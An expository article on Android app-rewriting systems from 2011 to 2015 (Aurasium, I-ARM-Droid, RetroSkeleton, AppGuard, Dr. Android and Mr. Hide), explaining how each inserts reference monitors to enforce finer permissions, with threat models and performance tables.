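# Android app rewriting for fine-grained permission enforcement

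## Background: Android permissions, app packages and monitors placed inside programs

App rewriting means changing a finished app package, without its source code, so that the app behaves differently. Between 2011 and 2015, several research groups applied it to Android. They took apps that other people had written, put a check in front of the sensitive calls, signed the changed packages with new keys and installed them on ordinary phones. The check could restrict a weather app to its own server, or return a fake number to a game that requested the phone's identity number. The best documented systems are Aurasium (SRI International and the University of Cambridge), Dr. Android and Mr. Hide (a pair of programs from the University of Maryland and UCLA), and AppGuard (Saarland University). Developers who connect AI agents to tools that third parties write and run face a similar problem today,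 because they also have to limit code they did not write.

### The sandbox and install-time permissions

On a desktop computer, a program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so a malicious game can read anything that person can read. Android separates apps more strictly, using an arrangement called the app sandbox. It assigns each app its own Linux user ID at installation and runs it in its own process. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then separates apps as it would separate human users on a shared Unix machine, so one app cannot read another's private files. Because the kernel enforces this separation, it applies to compiled machine code as well as interpreted code, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, Google's own description.

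A new app can do little harm inside its sandbox. It needs permissions to send text messages, read the contact list or use the network, and its developer lists these in the manifest, a file inside the app package. Before Android 6.0 introduced run-time prompts in 2015, the phone showed the user this list once, just before installation. *AppGuard* (Backes, Gerling and colleagues, 2012) described how the user had to accept every permission on the list or do without the app. The user could not refuse an individual permission, withdraw it later or attach a condition to it.

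*Retrofitting Privacy Controls to Stock Android* (von Styp-Rekowsky, 2019) explains that Android checks permissions in two places, the kernel and the system services. The kernel controls access to low-level resources. For example, an app with the INTERNET permission runs as a member of a special Linux group (number 3003, according to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL), and the kernel lets members of that group open network connections. System services are privileged programs that manage most other resources, such as location and telephony. Apps reach them through Binder, Android's mechanism for calls between processes.

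For example, an app gets the phone's IMEI, the number that identifies the handset, by calling getDeviceId() in Android's Java library. The library runs inside the app's own process. It packages the request and sends it through Binder to the telephony service. Binder also delivers the caller's user ID. The service checks whether that ID holds the READ_PHONE_STATE permission, then either returns the number or denies the request.

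The lookup determines only whether an app holds a permission. Once an app holds INTERNET, the kernel lets it contact any server. Xu, Saïdi and Anderson pointed out in *Aurasium* that text messaging had the same weakness, because once the user had granted the SMS permission, no further check kept the app from texting premium-rate numbers.

For *Dr. Android and Mr. Hide*, Jeon, Micinski and colleagues (2011) examined 19 of the most popular free apps by hand. They ran each app, read its privacy policy if it had one, and searched its code for calls that need a permission. All 19 apps requested INTERNET. Thirteen could have worked with access to only a list of named domains, though five of these lost some functionality under the researchers' prototype. Three used the network only to fetch advertisements. The remaining three, including a file manager that connects to whatever server its user enters,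 needed access to the whole Internet. The permission also allowed connections to other programs on the same phone, which few users would expect. On some HTC models, this let any app with INTERNET read detailed system logs.

The READ_PHONE_STATE permission combined two unrelated abilities. It let an app detect whether a call was in progress, which a music player needs to know so it can go silent when the phone rings, and it also let the app read the identity numbers of the handset and SIM card. Thirteen of the 19 apps requested it. Six of those used it only to read an identity number, and three only to be notified of changes such as an incoming call. The identity numbers are more sensitive because developers can use them to follow one device over time and link its data together, as *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) describes.

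Nineteen apps is a small sample, and the researchers chose it from the top of the charts. Xu and colleagues had a much larger one. They ran 3,031 apps under Monkey, a test program that produces random taps and other events, and recorded which permissions the apps actually exercised:

| Permission | Apps that requested it | Apps that used it during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2,686 | 1,305 |
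| Phone state | 1,243 | 378 |
| GPS location | 846 | 132 |

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that the figures in the right-hand column are too low, because random tapping misses many of an app's functions. Those figures also measure only whether an app used a permission at all, so the hand count is better evidence that the permissions themselves were too broad.

Some developers requested excess permissions because they were unsure which ones their apps needed. Android's documentation did not fully state which calls needed which permission, and Backes and colleagues argued that developers in doubt asked for too much so that their apps would work. They cited an earlier study in which about a third of the tested apps had more permissions than they needed.

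### What an app package contains

An Android app is distributed as a single file, the APK. It is a compressed archive in nearly the same format as a Java JAR file, and common tools can open it.

| Part of the APK | Contents |
|---|---|
| AndroidManifest.xml | The manifest, with the app's components and requested permissions |
| classes.dex | The app's main code, as Dalvik bytecode |
| resources.arsc, res, assets | Texts, screen layouts, images and other data |
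| lib | Native code libraries, if the app has any |
| META-INF | The signature, in the JAR format that Android used at the time |

The components in the manifest are the parts of an app that Android can start separately: screens, background services, receivers for system messages, and data stores that other apps may query. A monitor therefore has to be ready whichever component Android starts first.

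Developers in this period wrote most of their code in Java. Android's build tools turned it into Dalvik bytecode, a compact set of instructions for the Dalvik virtual machine on the phone. Android 5.0 replaced Dalvik with ART, a runtime that compiles the same bytecode into machine code on the device. The package format stayed the same, so apps could still be rewritten. Bytecode keeps the names of the library classes and methods it calls, so a request for a web connection appears in classes.dex as a call to java.net.URL.openConnection(). Free tools can disassemble classes.dex into one readable text file per class and reassemble it.

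Developers may also include native code, which consists of machine instructions usually compiled from C or C++, for speed or for direct access to low-level functions. Java code can call it through a standard interface. Native code retains very little of the original program's structure, and a rewriter that handles only bytecode cannot determine what it does.

Android does not install unsigned packages, but it accepts certificates that developers generate themselves. No outside authority has to vouch for the developer, so malware can also carry a valid signature. According to *Signing Your Applications*, Android's developer documentation from those years, the certificate identifies an app's author and is not used to decide which apps a user may install.

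A signature does establish common authorship. Android installs an update over an existing app only if the certificates match, and two apps with the same certificate may share a user ID and open private functions to each other. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), a description by Google engineers, explains that this is meant to prevent anyone but the developer, even the app store, from replacing an app's code. It also notes that the phone accepts whatever key it finds at the first installation, so the platform's guarantee doesn't cover a package that somebody altered before then. App rewriting depends on that limit, because Android treats a changed APK with a new signature as an app by a different author.

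### Reference monitors, outside and inside the program

A reference monitor watches a program as it runs and stops it when it is about to break a security policy. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) gives an operating system's control over files as an example. The program must not be able to tamper with the monitor, so operating systems keep theirs in memory that ordinary programs cannot write to. A monitor also needs complete mediation, which *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language* (Vanoverberghe and Piessens) defines as the guarantee that the monitor intercepts every security-relevant event. For example, an Android app can download a file through a web class or through a raw network socket, so a hostile app can bypass a monitor that checks only the web class by using a socket instead.

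By this standard, Android's kernel and system services were already decent reference monitors, because they were outside the app and the app could not bypass them by ordinary means. Their weakness was that the policy could allow an app to use the Internet but could not limit it to a particular server.

An inlined reference monitor puts the check inside the program, an approach pioneered by Erlingsson and Schneider. They argued that a monitor in a separate memory space slows the program, because the processor must switch to it for each check, and that its policies can cover only events that cross the boundary, such as system calls. They instead rewrote the compiled program, inserting code before every instruction to track the policy's state and then removing any of that code that could make no difference at that point. For the policy "send no messages after reading a file", the added code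 recorded whether a read had happened and halted the program at the first attempt to send afterwards. Erlingsson and Schneider built one version for Intel processors and another for Java bytecode. Policy authors could use more information in the bytecode version, because bytecode instructions carry details about classes and methods that Intel code has mostly lost. Since an inlined monitor shares the program's memory space, the rewriter has to ensure that the program cannot change the monitor's variables, jump past its code, or load new code that contains no checks.

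Halting an app is a crude response on a phone, because the user sees only a crash. The Android systems therefore adopted a later refinement that also lets the monitor suppress a call or replace it with another. Backes and colleagues had AppGuard return a harmless mock value in place of the refused data so that the app could keep running. For example, an app that requested contacts would find none.

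### Why researchers rewrote apps and left Android alone

Most earlier proposals for finer control changed Android itself. Apex, for instance, let users revoke permissions while an app was running, but it was a modification of Android's own software. To use such a system on a phone from a shop, the owner had to replace or alter the firmware. Backes, Gerling and colleagues (2013), in *AppGuard*, listed the obstacles to doing this. The owner has to root the phone, which may void the warranty and make the system unstable. Every manufacturer ships its own variant of Android, so somebody has to maintain the modification for each variant and through each update. Most people also lack the skill to root a phone and change its firmware. Rooting itself weakens security, because it lets processes start outside the sandbox, as Mayrhofer and colleagues define it.

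The other route was to persuade the companies to adopt researchers' extensions. Xu and colleagues judged it just as hard to bring together hundreds of manufacturers, Google and the mobile carriers, whose interests diverged. In 2019, von Styp-Rekowsky wrote that Google and the device makers had rarely adopted such extensions.

The sandbox that protects Android apps from one another also prevents an ordinary app from monitoring the others. One app cannot inspect another's memory, and it can attach as a debugger only if the other app's manifest allows this. Calls between apps need both sides to cooperate, which a misbehaving app has no reason to do. Researchers therefore turned to the app package, which they could change before installation without help from Google, the manufacturer or the app's developer.

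The Maryland and UCLA group published its report on Dr. Android and Mr. Hide on December 9, 2011. Dr. Android rewrites the app, and Mr. Hide is a separate service that performs sensitive operations on the app's behalf. Aurasium followed in 2012 with a monitor inside the app's own process. So did AppGuard, first reported in July 2012, and I-ARM-Droid, a system from the University of California, Davis, that appeared the same year. In October 2012, Jeon, Micinski and colleagues (2012) presented a revised version of *Dr. Android and Mr. Hide* at a workshop, adding a tool that estimates which narrower permissions an app needs. The Saarland group changed AppGuard's method of interception in 2013. In 2015 it stopped rewriting apps and published Boxify, which runs an unmodified app inside a controlled process.

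These rewriting systems share a threat model, a set of assumptions about who might attack and what the defender can rely on. They assume that the rewriter and the Android platform (the kernel, the system services and the libraries that come with the phone) work as designed, but they don't trust the app's code. Any mistake in the rewriter is therefore a security hole. Erlingsson and Schneider had already counted the software that analyses and modifies programs as part of the trusted base, the portion of a system whose failure breaks its security.

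The groups worried about different apps. Xu and colleagues pictured a user who downloads apps from dubious sources and passes each one through Aurasium before installing it, and they tested on known malware. Jeon and colleagues were more concerned with apps whose unneeded permissions could turn a bug into a breach, and they hoped developers would adopt the narrower permissions themselves. This difference affects how much a monitor has to withstand, because a malware author who knows about Aurasium can write code to disable it, while an advertising library that routinely collects identity numbers probably won't check for a monitor. Even a perfect monitor cannot control what an approved server does with the data it receives, and Jeon and colleagues noted that a permission for one domain still requires some trust in that domain.

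## Intercepting calls inside the app's own process

When a weather app fetches a forecast, its request passes through several layers of software before anything leaves the phone. Xu and colleagues traced the route of such a connection:

1. The app calls a Java class for web connections, such as HttpURLConnection.
2. Android's Java library turns this into a call to Socket.connect(), and then to OSNetworkSystem.connect(), the last Java method on the route.
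3. OSNetworkSystem.connect() calls compiled C++ code in one of Android's shared libraries, which are files of machine code that many programs use.
4. The C++ code calls connect() in the C library, a set of basic functions through which programs normally reach the operating system.
5. The C library makes a system call, and the Linux kernel opens the connection.

The first four steps take place inside the app's own process, where code that a rewriter has added can intervene without special privileges. Aurasium checks calls at step 4. I-ARM-Droid and RetroSkeleton, its successor from the same group, change the app's own call at step 1. AppGuard originally did the same, but its later version leaves the calls in the app's code unchanged and diverts them where they enter the Java library.

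### Aurasium: the C library

Android can load a shared library at any memory address, so the code in one library cannot contain a fixed address for a function in another. Each library instead has a table of function pointers (the memory addresses of the outside functions it uses), which Android fills in when it loads the library. To call connect(), the library's code looks up its address in the table and jumps there.

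When a rewritten app starts, Aurasium goes through every loaded library and overwrites entries in these tables with the addresses of its own functions. The C library is unchanged, and Aurasium's functions can still call it. Xu and colleagues wrote these functions in C++ because Java code cannot write to arbitrary memory. They wrote most of the policy code in Java.

For the weather app, Aurasium intercepts the Java library's calls to getaddrinfo(), which translates the server's name into a numeric address, and then to connect(), which receives that address. Aurasium can restrict the app to one domain or to a set of addresses. It can also look up the address in a list of malicious servers; the prototype uses a list from the network monitoring tool BotHunter. The user then sees a warning with the server's location and its rating on that list.

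In all, Aurasium watches nine functions in the C library and three in the library that contains the Dalvik virtual machine:

| Function | What Aurasium controls there |
|---|---|
| getaddrinfo(), connect() | Name lookups and network connections |
| ioctl() | Binder requests to system services and other apps |
| read(), write() | Access to private and shared files |
| dlopen() | Loading of native code |
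| fork(), execvp() | Starting other programs, such as the su command that gives root access on a rooted phone |
| open() | Access to the file that holds the user's earlier decisions |
| Three Dalvik functions for reflection (calling methods or changing data by name at run time) | Attempts by the app to alter Aurasium's own Java code |

ioctl() is the hardest of these calls to handle because, while connect() takes a simple numeric address, ioctl() takes a block of bytes whose meaning depends on the service receiving it. For example, an app sends a text message by calling SmsManager.sendTextMessage() with a phone number and the text. A Java object inside the app packs both into a sequence of bytes and passes it to Binder's library, which calls ioctl(). By then the number and the text are no longer separate Java values.

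Aurasium's C++ code unpacks the bytes to identify which service the app is calling, extract the arguments and rebuild the Java objects, so that the policy code can examine them. When Xu and colleagues ran FakePlayer, a malicious app that texts premium numbers, Aurasium displayed the destination and the text before the message went out.

Aurasium can also change the results an app receives. If the user refuses a request for the phone's identity number, the app receives a substitute. Queries to Android's databases return a Cursor, an object that steps through the results row by row. Aurasium replaces the Cursor with its own wrapper object so it can control which data the app reads.

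A rewritten app can make these decisions itself or leave them to the Aurasium Security Manager, a separate app that applies one set of rules to all the rewritten apps on a phone. Aurasium sends the manager only summaries of sensitive operations, because passing on every Binder call would be too slow.

Xu and colleagues released Aurasium's code under an open-source licence, which let others build on its interception. Vančo's *Dynamic Security Policy Enforcement on Android* (2016) added a way to track where private data goes after an app has read it.

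### I-ARM-Droid and RetroSkeleton: the app's own call instructions

*I-ARM-Droid*, by Davis, Sanders and colleagues, puts the check at the other end of the route, in the app's bytecode. Whoever sets up the rewriting lists the target methods by package, class, name and parameter types, and writes Java code to run in their place. For the weather app, the list would include java.net.URL.openConnection(). This method only prepares a connection object. Android doesn't contact the server until the app uses that object, so a check here comes before any traffic.

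The rewriter disassembles the app and finds every instruction that calls a target method. It changes each one to call a stub, a new method that it has added to the app. In simplified notation:

```
before:   invoke-virtual {v0}   URL.openConnection()
after:    invoke-static  {v0}   stub.URL.openConnection(URL)
```

The register v0, one of the numbered slots where Dalvik bytecode keeps its working values, holds the URL object with the forecast's address. The original instruction calls a method on that object, and the replacement instruction passes the object to the stub as an ordinary argument. Both instructions use the same registers in the same order, so the rewriter does not have to rearrange the surrounding code. The stub can examine the address and then call the original method, or it can return any other object of the right type.

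Davis and colleagues preferred stubs to copying the whole check into every call site, because with stubs the added code grows with the number of target methods rather than the number of calls. When they targeted only six methods in thirty popular apps, the rewriter still had to change 64 calls in a poker game and 656 in a radio scanner app.

Inheritance complicates the search for calls. A Java developer can define a new class that extends an existing one and inherits its methods. Davis and Chen (2013), in *RetroSkeleton*, give the example of DatagramSocket, an Android network class. If a developer extends it to create DevSocket and then calls DevSocket.bind(), a rewriter that searches only for DatagramSocket.bind() would miss the call, although it may run the same code.

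Both systems solve this by inserting a wedge class between the two. The wedge extends DatagramSocket and has its own bind() method containing the check, and the rewriter changes DevSocket to extend the wedge. A call to DevSocket.bind() now reaches the wedge if DevSocket has no bind() of its own, or if its bind() calls the inherited one. If DevSocket's bind() never calls the inherited method, the check does not run, which is usually right because the app has not used Android's bind().

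Constructors, the methods that set up new objects, were harder to intercept. Dalvik bytecode first reserves an empty object and then runs the constructor on it. Dalvik's rules forbid passing the empty object to a stub, so the stub creates a new object and the rewriter adds an instruction to put it in the expected register. If a second register still refers to the empty object, Android's bytecode checker may reject the app. Davis and Chen traced most of their failures to this problem. Their policy with the most constructors on its list failed in 76 of 1,119 apps. They knew they could fix the problem by updating every register that referred to the empty object, but had not implemented this.

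RetroSkeleton's main addition to I-ARM-Droid was a better way to write policies. The policy writer lists the target methods in the programming language Clojure and supplies either the Java code for each check or a function that generates it. For each method, RetroSkeleton prepares one piece of code that calls the original and another that refuses the call. If the method has no result, the refusal code returns nothing. Otherwise, it throws an error that the method can normally throw or, if there is none, returns an empty value.

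Davis and Chen used this to write a network policy covering methods in the URL, URLConnection, Socket and related classes. The policy allows a connection, denies it or shows the user a dialog. If the app attempts the connection in a background task, that task waits for the user's answer while the rest of the app stays responsive.

### AppGuard: from rewritten calls to redirected methods

The first version of AppGuard also changed the app's bytecode, but kept each original call in place. Backes and colleagues inserted a call to a guard method just before each original call and put an exception handler around both. An exception is Java's signal that something has gone wrong. It interrupts normal execution and goes to the nearest handler that accepts its type.

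One guard let a weather app connect only to wetter.com. If the address matched, the guard returned and the original openConnection() ran. If it didn't, the guard threw an IOException, which openConnection() also throws when a connection fails. Most apps already handle this exception, since phones often lose their connection.

This version could check only the calls that the rewriter found in the bytecode. It missed calls from native code and from code that the app downloaded after installation. A check at the start of openConnection() would catch those too, but the method belongs to Android's library, which AppGuard cannot change because it is part of the firmware.

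von Styp-Rekowsky got around this by changing the running app's memory. For every method, Dalvik keeps a record with a pointer to the method's instructions, together with details such as the number of registers it needs. AppGuard obtains the address of this record through GetMethodID(), a function in the standard interface between Java and native code. It saves the pointer to the original instructions, overwrites it with a pointer to a method of its own and adjusts the other details to match. The firmware stays as it was.

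The weather app's instruction still names URL.openConnection(). When Dalvik runs it, however, the record leads to AppGuard's method, which Backes and colleagues call a trampoline. In simplified form, with shortened names, it looks like this:

```
static URLConnection trampoline(URL address) {
    try {
        hostRule.check(address);
        httpsRule.check(address);
    } catch (MockResult m) {
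        return m.value();
    }
    return callOriginal(savedPointer, address);
}
```

If both checks return normally, the trampoline calls the original method through the saved pointer. If a check throws an IOException, the trampoline doesn't catch it, and the app receives it as an ordinary connection failure. To supply a mock value, a check throws a special exception containing that value, called MonitorException in AppGuard and MockResult in the code above. The trampoline catches this exception and returns the value to the app in place of the original method's result.

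The substitute can be a working result as well as a false or empty one. The sports app Endomondo encrypted its login but then went back to unencrypted HTTP, which exposed the token that identified the logged-in user. AppGuard's guard opened an encrypted connection to the same server and returned that instead. In a flashlight app, a guard on camera access returned an empty value, as if the phone had no camera, so the app lit up the whole screen.

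Backes and colleagues also designed mock values that represent real data the app may use but not read. A messaging app, for example, may need to check which of the user's contacts already have accounts. AppGuard gives it a meaningless reference in place of each phone number. When the app passes the reference to an approved method, the trampoline substitutes the real number. The policy could let the app compute a hash of the number (a fixed-length code derived from it) and send only the hash to the server. Hashing protects phone numbers less than it seems, because there are few enough possible numbers for a server to hash them all and compare.

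Since the redirection happens when the app starts, the rewriter only has to add code that loads the monitor before the app's own code runs. The 2013 version of AppGuard adds about 3.7 KB to the app's main code file, compared with about 45 KB for the first version, because it keeps the guards in a separate package. Rewriting the same release of WhatsApp on the same model of phone took 57.5 seconds with the first version and 27.7 seconds with the 2013 version. The user can also change a policy without rewriting the app again.

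### What the interception costs

RetroSkeleton reuses I-ARM-Droid's figures. The other groups timed their systems with small programs that repeat one call many times. These tests exaggerate the slowdown, because an ordinary app spends little of its time on watched calls. In the table below, the fourth and fifth columns are calculated from the published times, and the last column gives the percentage published with those times.

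| System and call | Without monitor | With monitor | Added per call (microseconds) | Increase computed from the times | Printed increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurasium, device information, 200 calls | 106 ms | 143 ms | 185 | 34.9% | 35% |
| Aurasium, last location, 200 calls | 41 ms | 55 ms | 70 | 34.1% | 34% |
| Aurasium, contact query, 200 calls | 1,270 ms | 1,340 ms | 350 | 5.5% | 14% |
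| I-ARM-Droid, adding a character to a text, 1 million calls | 680 ms | 790 ms | 0.11 | 16.2% | none |
| AppGuard 2012, creating a socket | 0.2879 ms | 0.3022 ms | 14.3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| AppGuard 2012, database query | 10.484 ms | 11.138 ms | 654 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| AppGuard 2012, opening the camera | 150.8 ms | 152.36 ms | 1,560 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| AppGuard 2013, creating a socket | 0.0186 ms | 0.0212 ms | 2.6 | 14.0% | 21.4% |
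| AppGuard 2013, database query | 19.5229 ms | 19.4987 ms | −24.2 | −0.1% | 0.8% |
| AppGuard 2013, opening the camera | 74.498 ms | 79.476 ms | 4,978 | 6.7% | 6.4% |

The clearest discrepancy is in Aurasium's contact query. Xu and colleagues printed an overhead of 14%, but an extra 70 ms on 1,270 ms is 5.5%, and they don't explain the difference. They also gave Aurasium's overhead as 14% to 35% in their text, although the times support a range of 5.5% to 35%. Backes and colleagues repeated the 14% to 35% range when they compared AppGuard with its rivals.

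None of AppGuard's three overhead percentages from 2013 matches its printed times, probably because each percentage is the median of the overheads calculated for individual runs. Von Styp-Rekowsky, whose thesis contains the same table, ran each test ten times and reported the median time with and without the monitor. He also describes the overhead as a median. A median of per-run overheads need not equal the overhead calculated from the two median times, so the 21.4% may be correct even though the printed times give 14.0%.

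The AppGuard figures are also noisy. Von Styp-Rekowsky noticed that monitored calls were sometimes faster than unmonitored ones, and suspected that other apps on the phone were interfering. The rows above were measured with the policies switched off, so they include only the time the detour adds, which should be about the same for every method. But the measured increase was 2.6 microseconds for creating a socket and almost 5,000 for opening the camera, so most of the camera figure is probably variation between runs.

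For the same reason, the table doesn't show which version of AppGuard is faster. Creating a socket without any monitor took about fifteen times as long in the 2012 test as in the 2013 test, on the same model of phone, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. Backes and colleagues repeated the 2012 figures in a short description of AppGuard published in 2013. Its abstract refers to checks inside the called method, but the system described in the text still rewrote the app's calls.

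Percentages are a poor way to rank the systems because each group timed different calls. I-ARM-Droid's 16% looks high because adding a character to a text takes less than a microsecond even without a stub. Davis and colleagues used a stub that only called the original method, so the 0.11 microseconds is close to the least time a stub could add on their phone. Aurasium's larger added times include unpacking Binder's bytes. Even so, two general benchmark apps ran almost as fast under Aurasium as without it. One scored 2,892 points instead of 2,900, and the other took 1,293 ms instead of 1,280.

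A blocked call can be much faster than a permitted one, because the app never performs the operation. In the 2012 test, Backes and colleagues measured 0.0248 ms for a refused socket, less than a tenth of the normal time.

### Which level to choose

Speed is little reason to choose one level over another, so the choice depends on what a monitor can intercept at each level and how hard the monitor is to write and maintain.

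| | Aurasium | I-ARM-Droid and RetroSkeleton | AppGuard, 2013 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any operation that goes through the watched C functions | Listed Java methods, when the app's bytecode calls them | Listed Java methods, whichever code calls them |
| What a check works with | Simple values, or objects rebuilt from bytes | The original Java objects | The original Java objects |
| Mock values | Altered Binder results and wrapper objects | Any object of the right type | Any object of the right type |
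| Android internals it relies on | Binder's data format | The published bytecode format | Dalvik's private method records |

The best argument for intercepting calls in the C library is that many interfaces call into it. Xu and colleagues point out that web classes and raw sockets both end up calling connect(). Aurasium can therefore cover the network, system services and files by intercepting a short list of functions.

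Intercepting calls at the Java level requires a list of every method that leads to a sensitive operation, and any omission leaves a way around the policy. Davis and colleagues make the user responsible for this list, but suggest starting from a map of Android methods and permissions that other researchers had compiled. AppGuard's list started from the same map. The list needs checking whenever a new Android version adds methods.

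The Java level gives access to operations that never reach the C library in a recognisable form. Backes and colleagues describe a policy that replaces MD5, an outdated hashing method, with a safer one. MD5 is pure calculation, so it never calls the functions Aurasium watches. AppGuard can also attach a check to a method in the app's own code. In the encryption app APG, Backes and colleagues intercepted the method that creates keys to reject weak passphrases.

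Redirecting HTTP to HTTPS is also easier at this level. By the time the app reaches connect(), its Java code has already chosen an unencrypted connection, so a monitor there would have to encrypt the traffic itself. Davis and Chen wrote such a policy using rules from HTTPS-Everywhere, a browser extension, and it switched requests to HTTPS in 226 of their 1,119 test apps.

Backes and colleagues objected more generally that Aurasium has to recover the arguments of each request from raw bytes. They quoted Xu and colleagues as saying that such work "is generally difficult to write and test". Xu and colleagues were describing native code in general, to explain why they kept most of their policy code in Java. The objection still partly holds, because the unpacking code is native. But the difficulty mainly affects whoever maintains Aurasium. Once the unpacking code has produced a phone number and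 a message text, a rule about premium numbers is as easy to write as it would be in AppGuard.

They also argued that mock values are hard to insert at the C library. Aurasium did return substitute identity numbers and wrapped database results there, but its authors had to prepare for each service. AppGuard's advantage is that a guard can return any Java object without this preparation.

The remaining objection was that Google could change Binder's data format at any time and break Aurasium. Xu and colleagues found that the format had stayed largely the same across Android 2.2, 2.3 and 3.x, and the one exception they noted came with Strict Mode, a debugging feature introduced in version 2.3. AppGuard's 2013 version has a similar weakness because it relies on the layout of Dalvik's method records. Backes and colleagues defended this on the ground that the layout had not changed since the first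 Android release. Google had not promised to keep either the Binder format or the method record layout stable.

Rewriting the app's calls, as I-ARM-Droid, RetroSkeleton and the first AppGuard did, is less likely to break when Android changes, because it relies only on the bytecode format and the names of public methods. Google cannot easily change either, since apps already installed on millions of phones depend on them. It could change Dalvik's internal records more freely, and they disappeared when Android moved to ART.

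## Moving the check into a separate process

An app rewritten by Aurasium, I-ARM-Droid or AppGuard keeps its original permissions, and only the code added to its own process enforces the narrower policy. Dr. Android and Mr. Hide take the permission away from the app and give it to a second app.

Mr. Hide, the second app, runs background services that hold the real Android permissions. Dr. Android rewrites the original app on an ordinary computer before the user installs it, adding a library called hidelib that has the same classes and methods as the parts of Android's library that need a permission. When the app calls one of these methods, hidelib sends the request through Binder to Mr. Hide, which checks it and carries it out.

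### How Dr. Android changes the app

The user gives Dr. Android an APK and a list of narrower permissions. RefineDroid, a companion tool, can suggest the list by searching the app's code for the domains and data it uses. Dr. Android then works through these steps:

1. It unpacks the APK with apktool, a free program for taking Android packages apart and rebuilding them.
2. It deletes the platform permission, such as INTERNET, from the manifest and adds Mr. Hide permissions in its place.
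3. It merges hidelib's bytecode into the app's classes.dex.
4. It changes references to Android's sensitive classes so that they refer to hidelib's versions.
5. It adds code that connects the app to Mr. Hide at startup.
6. It makes the same class replacements in the files that describe screen layouts, if they mention any of these classes.
7. It rebuilds the package and signs it with a new key.

A Dalvik file keeps its text strings, type names and method signatures in numbered lists called pools, and Android rejects a file whose pools are unsorted or contain duplicates. The app and hidelib almost certainly share some entries, such as the type name "void", so when Dr. Android merges the two in step 3, it has to remove the duplicates and sort each pool again.

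In step 4, Dr. Android replaces the name of a whole class wherever the app refers to it, whereas I-ARM-Droid replaces individual call instructions. For example, the app's references to Android's LocationManager become references to a hidelib class with the same methods. Dr. Android doesn't change hidelib's own references, so hidelib can pass calls that need no permission straight to Android.

Apps get a LocationManager from Android rather than creating one themselves. They call getSystemService() with the name of the service, and Android returns a generic Object, which the app casts to LocationManager. Jeon and colleagues had Dr. Android find this cast and replace it with a call that creates hidelib's manager, so they did not have to work out which of an app's many getSystemService() calls concerned location. This heuristic could miss unusual code.

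Rewriting an app is quick. When Jeon and colleagues processed 14 apps on a desktop computer in 2012, each took between 4 and 31 seconds. A baby monitor app needed one change to its bytecode, and a flashlight app needed 1,265.

### How Mr. Hide decides

An Android permission is only a name, so an app can request INTERNET but cannot request INTERNET for google.com. Jeon and colleagues got around this with a permission tree, an Android feature for defining a family of permissions whose names begin the same way. They wrote InternetURL(google.com), which allows connections to google.com and its subdomains, as a permission with this name:

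```
hidelib.permission.net.google_com
```

Dr. Android adds this permission name to the app's manifest. Android shows it to the user at installation, as it would any other permission, and records that the app holds it, so Android keeps track of which domains each app may contact. When a request arrives, Mr. Hide checks with Android whether the calling app has the right permission and returns a security error if it doesn't.

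The disadvantage is that a permission must be defined in Android before an app that requests it is installed. Mr. Hide therefore comes with a list of common domains and a screen for adding others. An app also cannot gain further permissions while it runs.

Network access took the most work. Jeon and colleagues took the source code of large parts of Android's network libraries, renamed the classes, recompiled them and put the copies in hidelib. In hidelib's copy, OSNetworkSystem.connect() calls Mr. Hide instead of Android's C++ code. Mr. Hide checks the app's permission before looking up the server's name or opening a connection.

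The connection stays in Mr. Hide's process. A program refers to an open connection by a file handle, a number that has meaning only within that program. Mr. Hide gives the app a substitute number and looks up the real handle whenever the app uses the substitute.

For contacts, Mr. Hide provides its own version of Android's contacts database at a different address, and hidelib directs the app's queries there. Some apps contain the original address as text in their code, so Dr. Android changes that text too. In the 2012 version, Mr. Hide returns only the fields that the app has permission to read, so an app could receive, for example, names and phone numbers without email addresses.

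The 2011 version instead filtered whole contacts, adding a condition to each query to exclude those marked as invisible. Jeon and colleagues called this more a demonstration than a practical design, because invisible contacts mostly hold information for apps, such as synchronisation accounts, that users don't want to see.

Mr. Hide reads the phone's position and cuts off the last digits of the coordinates, leaving them accurate to about 150 metres, or one city block. Jeon and colleagues decided against adding random noise because an app that collected enough noisy readings could calculate the user's location. When an app requests the phone's identity number, Mr. Hide returns a fixed false one.

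The 2011 version also had two permissions for advertising, AdsPrivate and AdsGeo. Under AdsPrivate, Mr. Hide sent the advertising network AdMob only the developer's account number, fetched each advertisement, and passed the picture to the app. AdsGeo let Mr. Hide also send the user's location. A free game could therefore show advertisements without network access of its own. AdMob's library checks whether the app has the INTERNET permission and shows nothing if it doesn't, so Dr. Android replaced the result of the check with the value for "granted".

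Jeon and colleagues noted that a malicious app could still leak a little information by switching between two account numbers or by varying the time between requests. The 2012 version supports five permissions, none of which prevents either kind of leak.

### What happens to a call that the rewriter misses

Suppose Dr. Android failed to redirect a routine in the weather app that opens connections. The routine requests a network socket from the kernel. Because the manifest no longer lists INTERNET, Android has not put the app in the group that may open sockets, and the kernel denies the request. This happens even if the routine is native code, was downloaded later, or calls its methods by name at run time.

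With an inlined monitor, a missed method lets the app bypass the policy without any sign to the user, whereas under Dr. Android the missed method shows up as a broken feature. In their 2013 report on AppGuard, Backes and colleagues accepted that the separate monitor is fail-safe in this respect, but warned that removing permissions could make an app with native code stop unexpectedly.

The app can also tamper with hidelib, which shares its process, but it gains little because hidelib has no permissions of its own. Binder still attaches the app's user ID to a forged request, and Mr. Hide checks that request like any other.

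This safeguard works only for permissions that Dr. Android removes. Music players that need call notifications have to keep READ_PHONE_STATE because Mr. Hide has no replacement for that use, so they can still access the real identity number. The file manager ASTRO has to keep INTERNET.

In the 2012 test, Dr. Android could replace 31 of the 35 platform permissions (89%) that Jeon and colleagues studied in 14 apps, with little harm to the apps. But they had picked apps that suited their prototype, so 89% is too high for apps in general. In the 2011 study of 19 apps, 40 of 66 uses (61%) of seven permissions were fully replaceable, and another 8 (12%) were replaceable with some loss of function.

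### What the extra process costs

Jeon and colleagues timed four operations on a Nexus S phone and averaged five runs of each. The last column below is calculated from their times.

| Test | Original app | Rewritten app | Slowdown | Added per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching 100 web pages over a local network | 16.241 s | 20.252 s | 25% | 40 ms |
| 100 contact queries | 0.634 s | 0.953 s | 50% | 3.2 ms |
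| 10 location updates | 15.004 s | 19.407 s | 29% | 440 ms |
| 1,000 ringtone changes | 1.257 s | 1.382 s | 10% | 0.125 ms |

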